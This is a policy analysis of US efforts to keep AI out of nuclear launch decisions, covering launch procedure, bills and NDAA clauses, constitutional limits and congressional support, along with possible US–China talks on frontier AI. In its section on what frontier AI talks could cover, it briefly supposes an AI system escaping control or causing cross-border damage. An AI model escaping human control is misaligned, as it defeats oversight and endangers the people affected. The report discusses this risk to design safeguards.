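# Nuclear human-control rules and frontier AI talks with China: which has lasting support in Washington?

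## What are the two agendas, and what forms can they take?

The United States and China both build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and hold nuclear weapons. People in Washington who worry about that combination have pursued two remedies. The narrower is a nuclear human-control rule, which is any law, policy or pledge that reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for people rather than machines. Members of Congress have written versions of it into bills and the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in Lima in November 2024. The broader remedy is government talks about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold such talks in 2026.

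The rule bars the US military from doing something it says it does not want to do. The talks concern a technology that both countries are competing to develop, which makes the talks harder to agree on and easier to attack at home.

### From warning to launch

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and he needs nobody's consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) traces this power to his constitutional role as commander in chief; his military advisers can advise him but must then pass on his order. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs the procedure, partly from interviews with former officials. If an enemy attacked first, it would run roughly as follows.

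1. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of missile engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to warning centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. Radars can confirm the track of an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch, depending on where it started.
2. Duty teams report how confident they are that the attack is real. Officers bring in more and more senior people and finally the president, or connect him immediately if the attack looks massive.
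3. The president hears his options. An aide who is always near him carries a briefcase with a menu of prepared strikes. He can pick one, ask planners for a new one, or wait.
4. He reads out a code from a card to prove who he is. Contrary to a common belief, this code does not unlock any weapon.
5. The Pentagon's command centre turns his order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, with the chosen plan, the launch time and the unlocking codes. This could take one minute.
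6. Crews check the message against codes in their own safes and launch. Land-based missiles can leave two minutes after the order arrives; submarines need about fifteen. Nobody can recall a missile once it has gone.

Experts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond to an attack. This short window explains much of the appeal of faster software and the unease about it. The president may also order a strike when no attack is under way. In that case there is more time, and Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command (the military command in charge of nuclear forces), told Knight-Boyle that the command centre would probably question the order and call in advisers before acting on it.

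### Where AI could enter

The people, sensors, computers and communications that support these steps make up nuclear command and control. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the subject cites an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, many of which the Pentagon is replacing. AI could be used at five points.

Early warning was automated first, decades ago. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes how computers were processing radar data for air defence in the 1950s, and how satellites could recognise missile plumes automatically by the 1970s. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes a more recent tool, Pathfinder, which merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture for the US–Canadian command that watches North American airspace. Newer machine learning could help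 tell a missile from space debris or a solar reflection. It could also spread a false alarm faster, or learn errors from data that an enemy had tampered with. At present, two independent kinds of sensor must agree before the system raises an alert. A model that merged both streams might weaken that check, because a single error could affect both.

Decision-support software shows commanders what is happening and how they could respond. Hays suggests that AI could simulate how an adversary would react to each option. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises the possibility that leaders will place false confidence in information that AI has shaped, a danger that has little to do with machines firing weapons. It argues that pledges of human control have drawn attention away from this problem.

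Targeting planners can already build a new strike plan during a crisis, but lawyers and several staffs review it before it reaches the president. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect AI tools that continuously produce and re-rank strike options as intelligence comes in. Faster tools would leave reviewers less time unless someone deliberately protects it.

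Transmission of orders is also partly automatic, since software can compose the authenticated message once a person has decided. AI could also detect jamming and reroute messages around it. Electronic locks closer to the weapon open only for an authorised code. Hays notes that their designers meant them to slow the process and leave room for a last human check, a purpose poorly served by software tuned for speed.

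The fifth point is the launch decision. According to Saltini and colleagues, US AI systems do not make this decision, though the researchers inferred much about the rest of the architecture because so much of it is classified. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. He was repeating a promise from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy.

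Read literally, "informing" extends the promise to early warning and decision support, which are already heavily automated. The phrase doesn't settle whether an officer who has ninety seconds to approve a computer's assessment counts as a human in the loop. China's position is vaguer still. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, finds its definition of human control unclear, and adds that the two countries differ so much in openness that outsiders struggle to judge at which stages either would apply the principle.

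### What frontier AI talks could cover

The agenda for frontier AI talks is less settled. The four obvious topics differ greatly in how much they would require the two governments to give up.

Model testing means checking, ideally before release, whether a system could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone build a weapon or break into a power grid. Saltini and colleagues describe classified testing already under way in the United States, in which the AI company Anthropic and the agency responsible for US warheads evaluate how Anthropic's Claude models perform in the nuclear domain and what risks they pose. Two governments could compare testing methods without handing over the models, although a detailed test can reveal a model's capabilities.

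Incident alerts would let one government warn the other that an AI system had escaped control or caused damage across a border, so that the other would not mistake an accident for an attack. The nearest precedents are nuclear crisis hotlines and advance notice of missile tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) classes these as risk reduction, which is less formal than arms control. These measures work only if governments use them. American and Chinese officials had discussed giving each other regular notice of missile launches, yet China reportedly gave the United States little warning of a submarine-launched test in July 2026.

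Misuse by non-state actors covers terrorists and criminals who get hold of a capable model. Neither government gains from that, so the two could share information about threats or agree on safeguards that developers should build in.

Limits on development would go furthest. They might cap the computing power used to train a model, or ban certain kinds of system until someone can show that they are safe. Each side would be giving up a possible advantage and would want a way to check that the other complied.

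### Six instruments, from weakest to strongest

Either agenda can take any of six forms. The table ranks them by formal legal strength.

| Instrument | Example | Who can undo it, and how |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders' statement | Biden and Xi in Lima, 2024 | Either leader, by contradicting it or letting it drop |
| Executive policy | 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | The president or defence secretary, by issuing a new policy |
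| Statement of policy in law | Section 1638 of the NDAA for fiscal 2025, on AI and nuclear safeguards | Congress, by passing another law; officials can neglect it in the meantime |
| Funding prohibition | Nearest case: section 154 of the NDAA for fiscal 2026, which held back some Air Force money until a report on an airborne command post arrived | Congress, by repealing it, or by not renewing it if it covers only one year's money |
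| Permanent law in the US Code | Title 10, section 499: a yearly review of nuclear command and control against cyberattack | Congress, by a new law that the president signs, or by two-thirds of both chambers over his veto |
| Treaty | New START, the US–Russian arms treaty of 2010 | Either party, by withdrawing under its terms; otherwise it ends on its expiry date |

The first two don't need a vote in Congress, which can hold hearings and ask for briefings but has no law to repeal. For example, Knight-Boyle explains that each new president decides whether to keep his predecessor's guidance on nuclear use or write his own.

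The same act of Congress can contain both a statement of policy and a funding prohibition, but they differ greatly in force. The statement declares what US policy is, and an official who ignores it faces no penalty. The prohibition forbids spending federal money on a specified activity, so an official who does so anyway breaks the law. Congress could use a prohibition to require human control, by barring money for a system that launches nuclear weapons without a person's decision, or to block talks with China, by barring money for them.

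The main difference between a permanent law and a one-year clause is that the permanent law doesn't need renewing. H.R. 8086, a bill in the current Congress, would write the State Department's nuclear risk reduction centre into law, nearly forty years after the Reagan administration set it up in 1987. Even a permanent law may face a constitutional limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* points out that it is unresolved whether Congress can restrict the president's power to launch nuclear weapons. A human-control rule probably avoids most of this difficulty, because it leaves the decision with the president and only stops a machine from taking it. But a president who wanted to delegate part of the decision to software could still claim the right to do so.

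A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which makes it the hardest of the six forms to obtain. Leaving can be easier. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote. China can be a party to a treaty or a leaders' statement, but not to the other four forms, such as an act of Congress, which binds only Americans.

### How Congress makes the NDAA

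Three of the six instruments can be included in the NDAA, the annual law that sets defence policy and authorizes defence spending. A separate appropriations law provides the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes the NDAA process, which begins with the president's budget request in February. The House and Senate armed services committees hold hearings, then each reviews its own bill and votes on amendments, first in subcommittee and then in full committee. The Senate committee generally does this review and voting behind closed doors.

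On the House floor, a special rule sets which amendments members may offer. It sometimes allows hundreds, and the House adopts many of them in batches. The Senate has at times considered more than a hundred amendments, and may need 60 votes to end debate. Negotiators from both chambers then agree on one text, traditionally in a conference committee. Neither chamber can amend the conference report, so each votes on it as a whole before the president signs or vetoes the entire bill.

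Members attach unrelated measures to the NDAA because it reliably passes. Fiscal 2025 was the 64th year in a row with an enacted NDAA, and another followed for fiscal 2026. The 2025 act ran to 794 pages and authorized $883.7 billion. The Well News' *The National Defense Authorization Act* reports that most of those involved regard it as the "must pass" bill of any Congress, and the advocacy group Concerned Veterans for America's *What is the NDAA and why should you care about it?* describes members attaching pet projects to it for that reason. A clause that would never get its own vote can become law this way, though negotiators may drop or soften it in conference to get a deal.

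Nuclear measures face fewer procedural obstacles than diplomatic ones. Both armed services committees have a strategic forces subcommittee that routinely handles nuclear command and control. A clause about talks with China may fall partly under the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Before a member can offer such an amendment, the House armed services committee typically wants a letter from the other committee's chair waiving its claim to jurisdiction, so a reluctant chair can stop the amendment early. Committees also give instructions in the reports that accompany their bills, though these are weaker than any clause in the act itself. For example, the Senate committee's report for fiscal 2027 directs Pentagon officials to brief Congress on nuclear and space risk reduction with Russia and China.

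### Durability

A policy is durable if it stays in force and in use after the presidency or control of Congress changes hands. The definition includes use because a commitment that nobody has withdrawn may still have no effect on what officials do. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear whether the United States or China has taken any steps in line with the Lima statement.

Commitments with more legal force do not always last longer. Presidential control of nuclear launch rests largely on policy tradition, according to Knight-Boyle, and was first written down in a 1948 National Security Council paper. Every administration since has kept it. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Five nuclear powers restated this in January 2022, and the American, Russian and Chinese leaders did so again in November 2026.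 By contrast, New START, which had the Senate's consent, expired in February 2026.

Anyone deciding where to focus diplomatic effort has to weigh how long support in Washington will last, because talks with a foreign government can take years to produce anything and a presidential term lasts four. Chinese negotiators can see this too, and have less reason to make a concession in return for a promise that the next president may abandon. Durability is only one consideration, though. A rule that lasts thirty years adds little safety if it forbids something nobody intended to do. An alert line could be very useful even if it works for only two years, provided a serious accident happens in that time.

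## What do the nuclear human-control measures actually say?

Since 2023, members of Congress have drafted at least six texts on AI and nuclear launch. One, section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA, is law, but only as a statement of policy. The rest are dead or pending. The texts cover different steps between warning and launch, and only some would impose any obligation, though they sound similar in summary.

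### The Block Nuclear Launch bill of 2023

The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, a U.S. Senate bill from Ed Markey and three colleagues, consists mostly of findings, which give the sponsors' reasons and have no legal effect. The sponsors quote the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's promise to keep a human in the loop. They also cite the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, which wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only people can authorise nuclear use and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. By the sponsors' own account, much of the bill would put existing policy into law.

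The bill then gives a "sense of Congress," a formal opinion that is also nonbinding. It contains the bill's plainest sentence: "any decision to launch a nuclear weapon should not be made by artificial intelligence."

The binding part, section 4, forbids spending federal money to use "an autonomous weapons system that is not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a launch. The ban covers money for "any fiscal year", so Congress would not have had to renew it.

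How much the bill would have banned depends on two definitions. The first comes from the Pentagon's directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapons system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The bill fixes this definition as of the date of enactment, so the Pentagon could not have narrowed the ban later by rewriting its directive. The second is the bill's own definition of "meaningful human control" as human control of "the selection and engagement of targets" and of "the time, location, and manner of use".

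That second definition lists what people must control but doesn't define control. A planner who spends a week choosing targets controls their selection, but it is less clear that a president does so by approving a list that software drew up a minute earlier.

The first definition leaves a bigger gap. Software that recommends targets and then waits for a response cannot engage anything by itself, so it is not an autonomous weapons system. The ban therefore doesn't cover it, even though the bill mentions target selection.

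The ban also applies only to money spent on using such a system, so the Pentagon could have researched, built and installed one without breaking this law.

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and proposals, lists the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) as defunct.

### Two amendments that went nowhere

Representative Ted Lieu of California, who backed the same effort in the House, tried to add a human-control requirement to the fiscal 2024 defence bill. The first version of his proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (2023), requires the secretary of defence to "ensure that meaningful human control is required to launch any nuclear weapon", but does not prohibit funding. It defines control almost word for word as the Senate bill does. Lieu cut that definition within two weeks, and the revised amendment is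 a single sentence.

The duty is wider than Markey's ban in that it covers every nuclear weapon, not only those an autonomous system might fire. It would also have applied before any crisis, because the secretary would have had to ensure that equipment and procedures required a person. But "meaningful" was not defined, so the secretary would have decided what it meant. The shorter version also no longer mentions targets.

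The amendment does not seem to have become law. When section 1638 passed more than a year later, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode said that "until today, there were zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems" (Encode, *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*).

In July 2024, Markey proposed a milder measure as an amendment to the Senate's fiscal 2025 defence bill. The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), stated a policy that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. Its wording is close to that of the Nuclear Posture Review, and it contains no funding prohibition and no definition. The Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, which left it available to be called up later.

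### Section 1638, the clause that became law

The House included its own human-in-the-loop statement in its fiscal 2025 bill, while the Senate's version had nothing similar. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Final Summary*, negotiators kept the House provision but replaced "human in the loop" with "positive human actions".

AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the enacted text, in which Congress first encourages military use of AI. Congress sees opportunities to strengthen strategic communications and early warning networks, make planning more efficient, and improve the modelling that helps maintain the stockpile. It then asks for "particular care" that AI doesn't make the most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

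Under the policy statement, which comes second, AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the functioning of weapons, the checks that prove an order is genuine, or "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

The enacted principle is narrower than Markey's amendment, which covered both "informing" and "executing" the president's decisions. It covers only execution, so it doesn't require a person between a sensor and the president's screen. But the phrase "positive human actions" is an improvement, because it makes it fairly plain that somebody has to do something, such as turn a key, and that failing to stop a machine is not enough. The act doesn't define the phrase, however.

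Two smaller drafting choices also weaken section 1638. Congress wrote "should not" rather than "shall not", and it treated the human-action requirement as an existing principle that AI should not erode. If a later administration dropped that principle, the section would not clearly restore it.

Encode, which helped develop the provision, reads it as permitting AI in early warning and communications while ensuring that people keep the final authorisation. The text supports the first half of that reading, but "ensuring" is too strong because the clause forbids nothing and requires no report to Congress. The clause does give members a statement in law, with no expiry date, that they can cite when questioning officials at a hearing.

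Congress does not appear to have added a clause on nuclear launch the following year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, compile the major AI provisions of the fiscal 2026 act, which has nearly two dozen AI provisions. They discuss none on nuclear launch, though their list may omit a minor clause.

The closest provisions concern autonomous weapons and advanced AI in general. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of waiving directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons. Section 1535 creates a steering committee of senior officials, whose report is due on 31 January 2027 and must include guardrails that maintain appropriate human decision-making. At the end of June 2026, no public document showed whether the committee existed. Both sections could affect nuclear systems, but neither sets rules for launching nuclear weapons.

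### The Senate committee's text for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its fiscal 2027 bill on 10 June 2026. The bill would bar the military from using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Unlike Markey's 2023 ban, which applied to a type of weapon, the committee's ban applies to a decision, so nobody would have to show that the machine was an autonomous weapons system. It also avoids the word "meaningful". The Pentagon would break the law if AI made the decision, even if people were watching closely.

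The committee did not ban AI in nuclear targeting. Software could still choose aim points, rank strike plans and recommend one to the president. How much the measure limits AI therefore depends largely on what counts as a decision, including whether accepting a recommendation does.

The ban is part of a longer set of rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. Breaking Defense (2026), a trade publication, quotes the committee's summary, which lists testing requirements, "prohibited uses" and a central repository for incident reports. Personnel would have to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from directive 3000.09 that the Arms Control Association points out has never been clearly defined. The committee tries to make it more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that there be records of the data and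 logic behind each choice of target. An AI tool for nuclear targeting might have to meet these standards even though the nuclear ban itself doesn't cover it.

Much of the framework comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill that Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced two days before the committee finished. Its opening policy is to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", under "continuous and rigorous human oversight". So the nuclear ban is an exception in a framework that favours military AI.

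The Coons–Reed bill would add section 4577 to title 10 of the US Code. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a copy of the committee's bill, lists a section 1647 in its table of contents with the same heading as the Coons–Reed section. If section 1647 also adds its text to title 10, and that text includes the nuclear ban, the ban would be permanent law.

Section 1511 of the same committee bill, which protects the land-based missile force, is drafted more tightly. It forbids spending fiscal 2027 money to lower the missiles' alert level or cut their number below the legal minimum. Because the Pentagon also "may not otherwise take any action" to do either, an official who used other money would still break the law.

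### Gillibrand's targeting ban

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on 2 June. Section 6 would bar the Pentagon from using AI for the "selection" of nuclear targets or for the "execution" of a nuclear launch or detonation. The Pentagon could ask Congress to approve particular autonomous weapons that the bill would otherwise ban, but it could not use that procedure to avoid the nuclear restrictions.

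The word "execution" makes Gillibrand's ban broader than the committee's, which covers only the "decision to initiate" and stops applying once a president has decided. Her ban would still apply to software that composes the launch message or routes it around jamming, if that software counts as AI.

Section 6 does not mention the decision to launch. That decision falls under section 4, which makes it Pentagon policy that AI may offer analysis and recommendations but "may not substitute for accountable human judgment" in decisions on the use of force. The omission is probably harmless, since a machine could hardly launch a weapon without also choosing a target or executing the launch.

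Sections 3 and 6 overlap awkwardly. Section 3 lists "high-consequence" uses of AI that the Pentagon may deploy only after a very senior official approves them in writing. The official must first ensure that there has been testing, a legal review and a record of how the system can fail, and the armed services committees normally get 15 days' notice. The first use on the list is AI for selecting nuclear targets or executing a nuclear launch, which section 6 bans outright. The ban would presumably prevail. But if negotiators dropped section 6 as too strict and kept section 3, the bill would contain a procedure for approving a use that its author wanted to forbid.

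Section 6 also makes exceptions to the nuclear ban and the two bans listed with it, for uses such as cyber defence and warnings of specific threats to personnel or installations. Gillibrand's drafters probably wrote these exceptions with the bill's limits on domestic surveillance in mind, but the wording would help the Pentagon argue that AI in missile warning remains lawful.

### Does the House have a counterpart?

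The House bill for fiscal 2027 seems to have no matching clause. Basumallik and colleagues describe a House provision that would give the Pentagon a year to revise its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy would have to "preserve existing human command responsibility for the use of force" and include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and stops it. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* also mentions a programme for reporting AI incidents. Neither account mentions nuclear launch, though neither lists everything in the bill.

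The two chambers had no agreed text by mid-October 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), dated 15 October, still compared the bill the House had passed with the one the Senate committee had approved. A clause that only one chamber wants can survive, as the House's did in 2024, but its wording changed in the negotiations.

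### One strike under each text

Suppose satellite and radar data indicate incoming missiles. An AI system merges the data and rates the attack as almost certainly real. It ranks the possible responses and recommends one, with a list of targets. The president has less than ten minutes to decide. He asks two questions, approves the recommendation after four minutes and reads out his code. Officers send the order, and crews launch.

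| Text | Legal force | Does it forbid this strike? | What the answer turns on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Markey's 2023 bill | Funding prohibition; defunct | Probably not | A tool that recommends and waits is not an autonomous weapons system |
| Lieu's 2023 amendment | Duty on the secretary of defence; apparently never law | Unclear | Whether four minutes of review is "meaningful" control |
| Markey's 2024 amendment | Statement of policy; never law | No, but it may breach the policy | Whether people took part in "informing" the president |
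| Section 1638 | Statement of policy; in force | No | People approved the order and carried it out |
| Senate committee, fiscal 2027 | Ban on the Pentagon; pending | Probably not | The president made the decision, on a machine's advice |
| Gillibrand's bill | Ban on the Pentagon; pending | Probably, if the AI chose the targets | Whether recommending a target counts as "selection" |

Gillibrand's bill is the hardest case, but it is probably best read as banning AI from recommending targets. It forbids using AI "for" the selection of targets, and a tool that produces the target list serves that purpose. If recommending did not count, the Pentagon could avoid the ban simply by having a person approve the AI's list. A Pentagon lawyer could still argue that the AI only recommended, that the president selected, and that section 4 expressly allows recommendations.

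Even under the stricter reading, it is much less clear that the AI selected any target if human planners had chosen the targets months earlier and the AI only ranked their finished plans.

The one law in force permits this strike, and the clause with the best chance of becoming law probably would too. That may be what most of the drafters want. A president who receives good analysis quickly has more time to think, and a ban on all software advice would also remove tools that catch errors. The objection is that four minutes is enough time to accept or reject a recommendation but hardly enough to examine it, and rejecting a high-confidence recommendation while missiles are in the air takes unusual nerve. A launch can then comply with every rule about who decides even if the software's recommendation in effect determined the outcome.

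Gillibrand's Senate bill does the most about this. For high-consequence uses that the Pentagon deploys, it requires decision-makers who are trained in the system's failures and can override it in practice. They must also have the information needed to understand its main recommendations, "to the extent technically feasible". That qualification could excuse a lot of missing information with today's large models. None of the six texts sets a minimum time for review or requires a second opinion that doesn't depend on the same software.

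The launch rules would matter more if the president had signed an order a year earlier telling the system to launch a set plan if it detected a large attack and could not reach him. No person would then act on the day of the attack. Markey's 2023 bill would forbid funding this, because nobody would control when the weapons were used. Gillibrand's bill would forbid it because AI would be executing the launch. It would also contradict section 1638, since no positive human action would carry out the president's decision, but it would not break any enforceable rule.

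The Senate committee's clause should also cover this case, but a lawyer could argue that the president made the decision when he signed the order and that the machine only checked whether his conditions had been met. Markey's definition of control rules out that argument because it mentions time. Adding a sentence to the committee's clause that requires a person to decide after the warning arrives would also rule it out.

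### How far can Congress bind the president?

The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise, fund and regulate the armed forces, and it gives the president command of them. A rule on nuclear launch could fall under either Congress's power to regulate or the president's power to command.

The precedents give Congress a decent case. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804) the Supreme Court held a navy captain liable for seizing a ship on presidential orders that went beyond what Congress had authorised. In *Youngstown* (1952) it stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. The opposing view goes back at least to Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who wrote in 1866 that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns".

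Under this division, a rule against building or fielding an automatic launch system is the safest for Congress because it concerns the forces' equipment. A ban on letting a machine decide to launch is nearly as safe, since the president can still order any strike he likes. The targeting ban is more open to challenge because choosing targets is close to the core of command, and a president could complain that Congress had denied him his best analysis in the middle of an attack. Gillibrand's supporters could answer that Congress routinely decides which tools the military may buy and use.

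A bill can also run into this problem by accident. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend targets or courses of action. For each such system, it requires a "designated commander", the highest-ranking commissioned officer with authority over it, to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". That makes sense for a drone unit, but a president is not a commissioned officer. Applied literally to a nuclear weapon, the rule would give a general the final say over a presidential order, and a president would have about the strongest possible constitutional objection to it.

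Congress is in its strongest position when it prohibits funding, but presidents have defied funding prohibitions too. In 2014 the Obama administration traded five Guantánamo Bay detainees for a captured American soldier without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that a spending law required. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law. The administration maintained that applying the requirement in those circumstances would be unconstitutional, and the exchange was not reversed. Congress has kept restricting Guantánamo transfers, and the committee bill for fiscal 2027 would extend the restrictions again.

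A nuclear dispute would leave even less room for a remedy after the fact, because no court could rule between the warning and the launch. The remaining check would be an officer who believed the order was unlawful, but the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about whether an order complies with the laws of armed conflict would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. The officer would find it harder to raise doubts about whether a machine had in effect made the decision, because he would see a valid code and a presidential order but know little about the screen that prompted the order.

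Any of these rules would therefore have most of its effect in peacetime, when the Pentagon writes requirements for new software, tests it and pays contractors. A program manager who knows that the law forbids AI from initiating a launch will not ask a company to build that function. Section 1638 gives program managers a reason to hesitate, and the committee's ban would make it a legal duty. But the ban covers only the final decision to launch, and most of the software the Pentagon is likely to buy for its nuclear forces is used before that point.

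## How broad is support in Congress for keeping AI out of nuclear launch?

Democrats have written nearly every measure in Congress to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons, and few Republicans have sponsored one. Republican majorities have still allowed such language into two defence bills, in the House in 2024 and in the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2026. Both parties have therefore supported the idea, but most of the Republican support has consisted of accepting a clause, which members can do without caring much whether it stays in the bill.

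### Who sponsored the measures

Republican sponsorship peaked in 2023, when Ted Lieu's House companion to Markey's Senate bill had 26 sponsors, 21 Democrats and five Republicans. Among the Republicans, Ken Buck of Colorado helped introduce the bill, and Alexander Mooney of West Virginia, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Zachary Nunn of Iowa and Marcus Molinaro of New York signed on. Buck and Mooney were firm conservatives while the other three held competitive seats, so the idea appealed to more than one wing of the party.

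The five Republican sponsors made up about 2% of the Republicans then in the House, compared with about 10% for Democrats. Both shares are low, but most members never sponsor most of the bills they would vote for, so a short list is weak evidence of opposition. It does suggest that few Republicans thought the issue worth their time. At least three of the five have since left the House. Buck resigned in March 2024, and Mooney and Molinaro left after that year's elections.

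Markey's version had no Republican sponsor at all. Two Democrats and an independent joined him.

| Measure | Named backers | How far it got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lieu's House bill, 2023 | 21 Democrats, 5 Republicans | Never left committee |
| Markey's Senate bill, 2023 | 3 Democrats, 1 independent | Never left committee |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Encode credits three Democrats | Became law inside the NDAA |
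| Coons–Reed bill, 2026 | 2 Democrats | Senate committee put most of it into its defence bill |
| Gillibrand's bill, 2026 | 1 Democrat | Senate committee left out its nuclear targeting ban |

Encode calls section 1638 "bipartisan-passed", but the three "congressional champions" it names are Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs, all Democrats. Lieu's office says he and Markey wrote the provision. In September 2026 they sent Trump a letter, which no Republican signed, asking him to seek a matching promise from Xi. National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China's pledge on human control* describes the letter.

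Some Republicans work with Democrats on related subjects. In September, Jim Banks of Indiana joined Gillibrand on a bill that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report acute security risks within 72 hours. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), that reporting system grew out of Gillibrand's June bill on military AI. The joint bill does not include the nuclear restrictions.

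### What each route through Congress reveals

A roll-call vote on the NDAA usually reflects a member's view of the whole act rather than any one section. The House passed the final fiscal 2025 act, which contained section 1638, by 281 to 140, and the Senate passed it by 85 to 14. Many House Democrats voted no because the act restricted medical care for transgender children of service members, so the totals don't show how many members support or oppose human control over nuclear weapons.

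In a voice vote, members shout yes or no and the chair decides which side was louder. No names are recorded, and the result doesn't mean that everyone agreed. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment by voice vote that gives the military more access to the parts and data it needs to repair equipment. MeriTalk reported that the committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, opposed it. A voice vote shows only that no opponent thought it worth forcing a count, or that opponents expected to lose one.

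Committee leaders also bundle amendments into blocks and pass each block with one vote, so a member can't vote against one amendment without voting against the rest. The leaders of both parties have usually agreed to the amendments in a block, but most members may not have read them.

The 2026 nuclear ban seems to have taken a fourth route. The Arms Control Association reports that the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted the Coons–Reed language into the base text, the draft a committee starts from. Removing anything from the base text requires a majority. Acceptance at that stage is better evidence of Republican support than inclusion in a block of amendments, because the majority controls the draft and could easily have left the language out. It is weaker evidence about individual Republicans, who never had to take a public position.

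O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, instead describe part of the same framework as an amendment from Mark Kelly of Arizona that the committee adopted. Both accounts may be right, because the base text already drew heavily on a bill Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, and Kelly could have added more during the closed sessions. Either way, Republicans had the votes to stop it.

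### The fiscal 2027 bill

The bill that carries the nuclear ban has had a much harder year than the ban itself.

| Stage in 2026 | Vote | Who voted no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House committee, 4 June | 44–12 | Democrats only |
| Senate committee, second week of June | 18–9 | Kelly among others |
| Senate, on starting debate, 14 July | 50–46, short of the 60 needed | Democrats |
| House passage, 22 July | 219–206 | Nearly all Democrats, seven Republicans |

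The House committee had approved its fiscal 2024 bill by 58 to 1, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, so a dozen votes against was a marked change. Republicans hold 14 of the 27 seats on the Senate committee, so at least four non-Republicans must have voted for the bill.

Accounts of the House vote count conflict. MeriTalk reports 219 to 206 and names six Democrats who voted yes and seven Republicans who voted no. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reports 216 to 212. Both describe the vote as largely along party lines.

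The Democrats' reasons had little to do with AI. Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, cited Trump's military actions against Iran and the bill's size when his party refused to begin debate. Kelly had helped write the bill's rules on human responsibility for the use of force, but he voted against the bill in committee because it cost $1.15 trillion and because Trump had gone to war with Iran in defiance of Congress.

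In July, Senate Democrats held up a bill containing a nuclear ban that members of their own party had drafted. House Republicans passed a bill that seems to have no nuclear ban. Votes on the NDAA are therefore a poor measure of support for the ban, since most of the members who drafted it would be counted as opponents.

The Senate never debated the bill, but staff from the two chambers began merging their versions in September. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the chairs and senior minority members of the two armed services committees planned to begin meeting in the second half of November, and that neither chamber was likely to vote before December. If the leaders reach a deal this way, the nuclear ban could become law without the full Senate considering an amendment to it.

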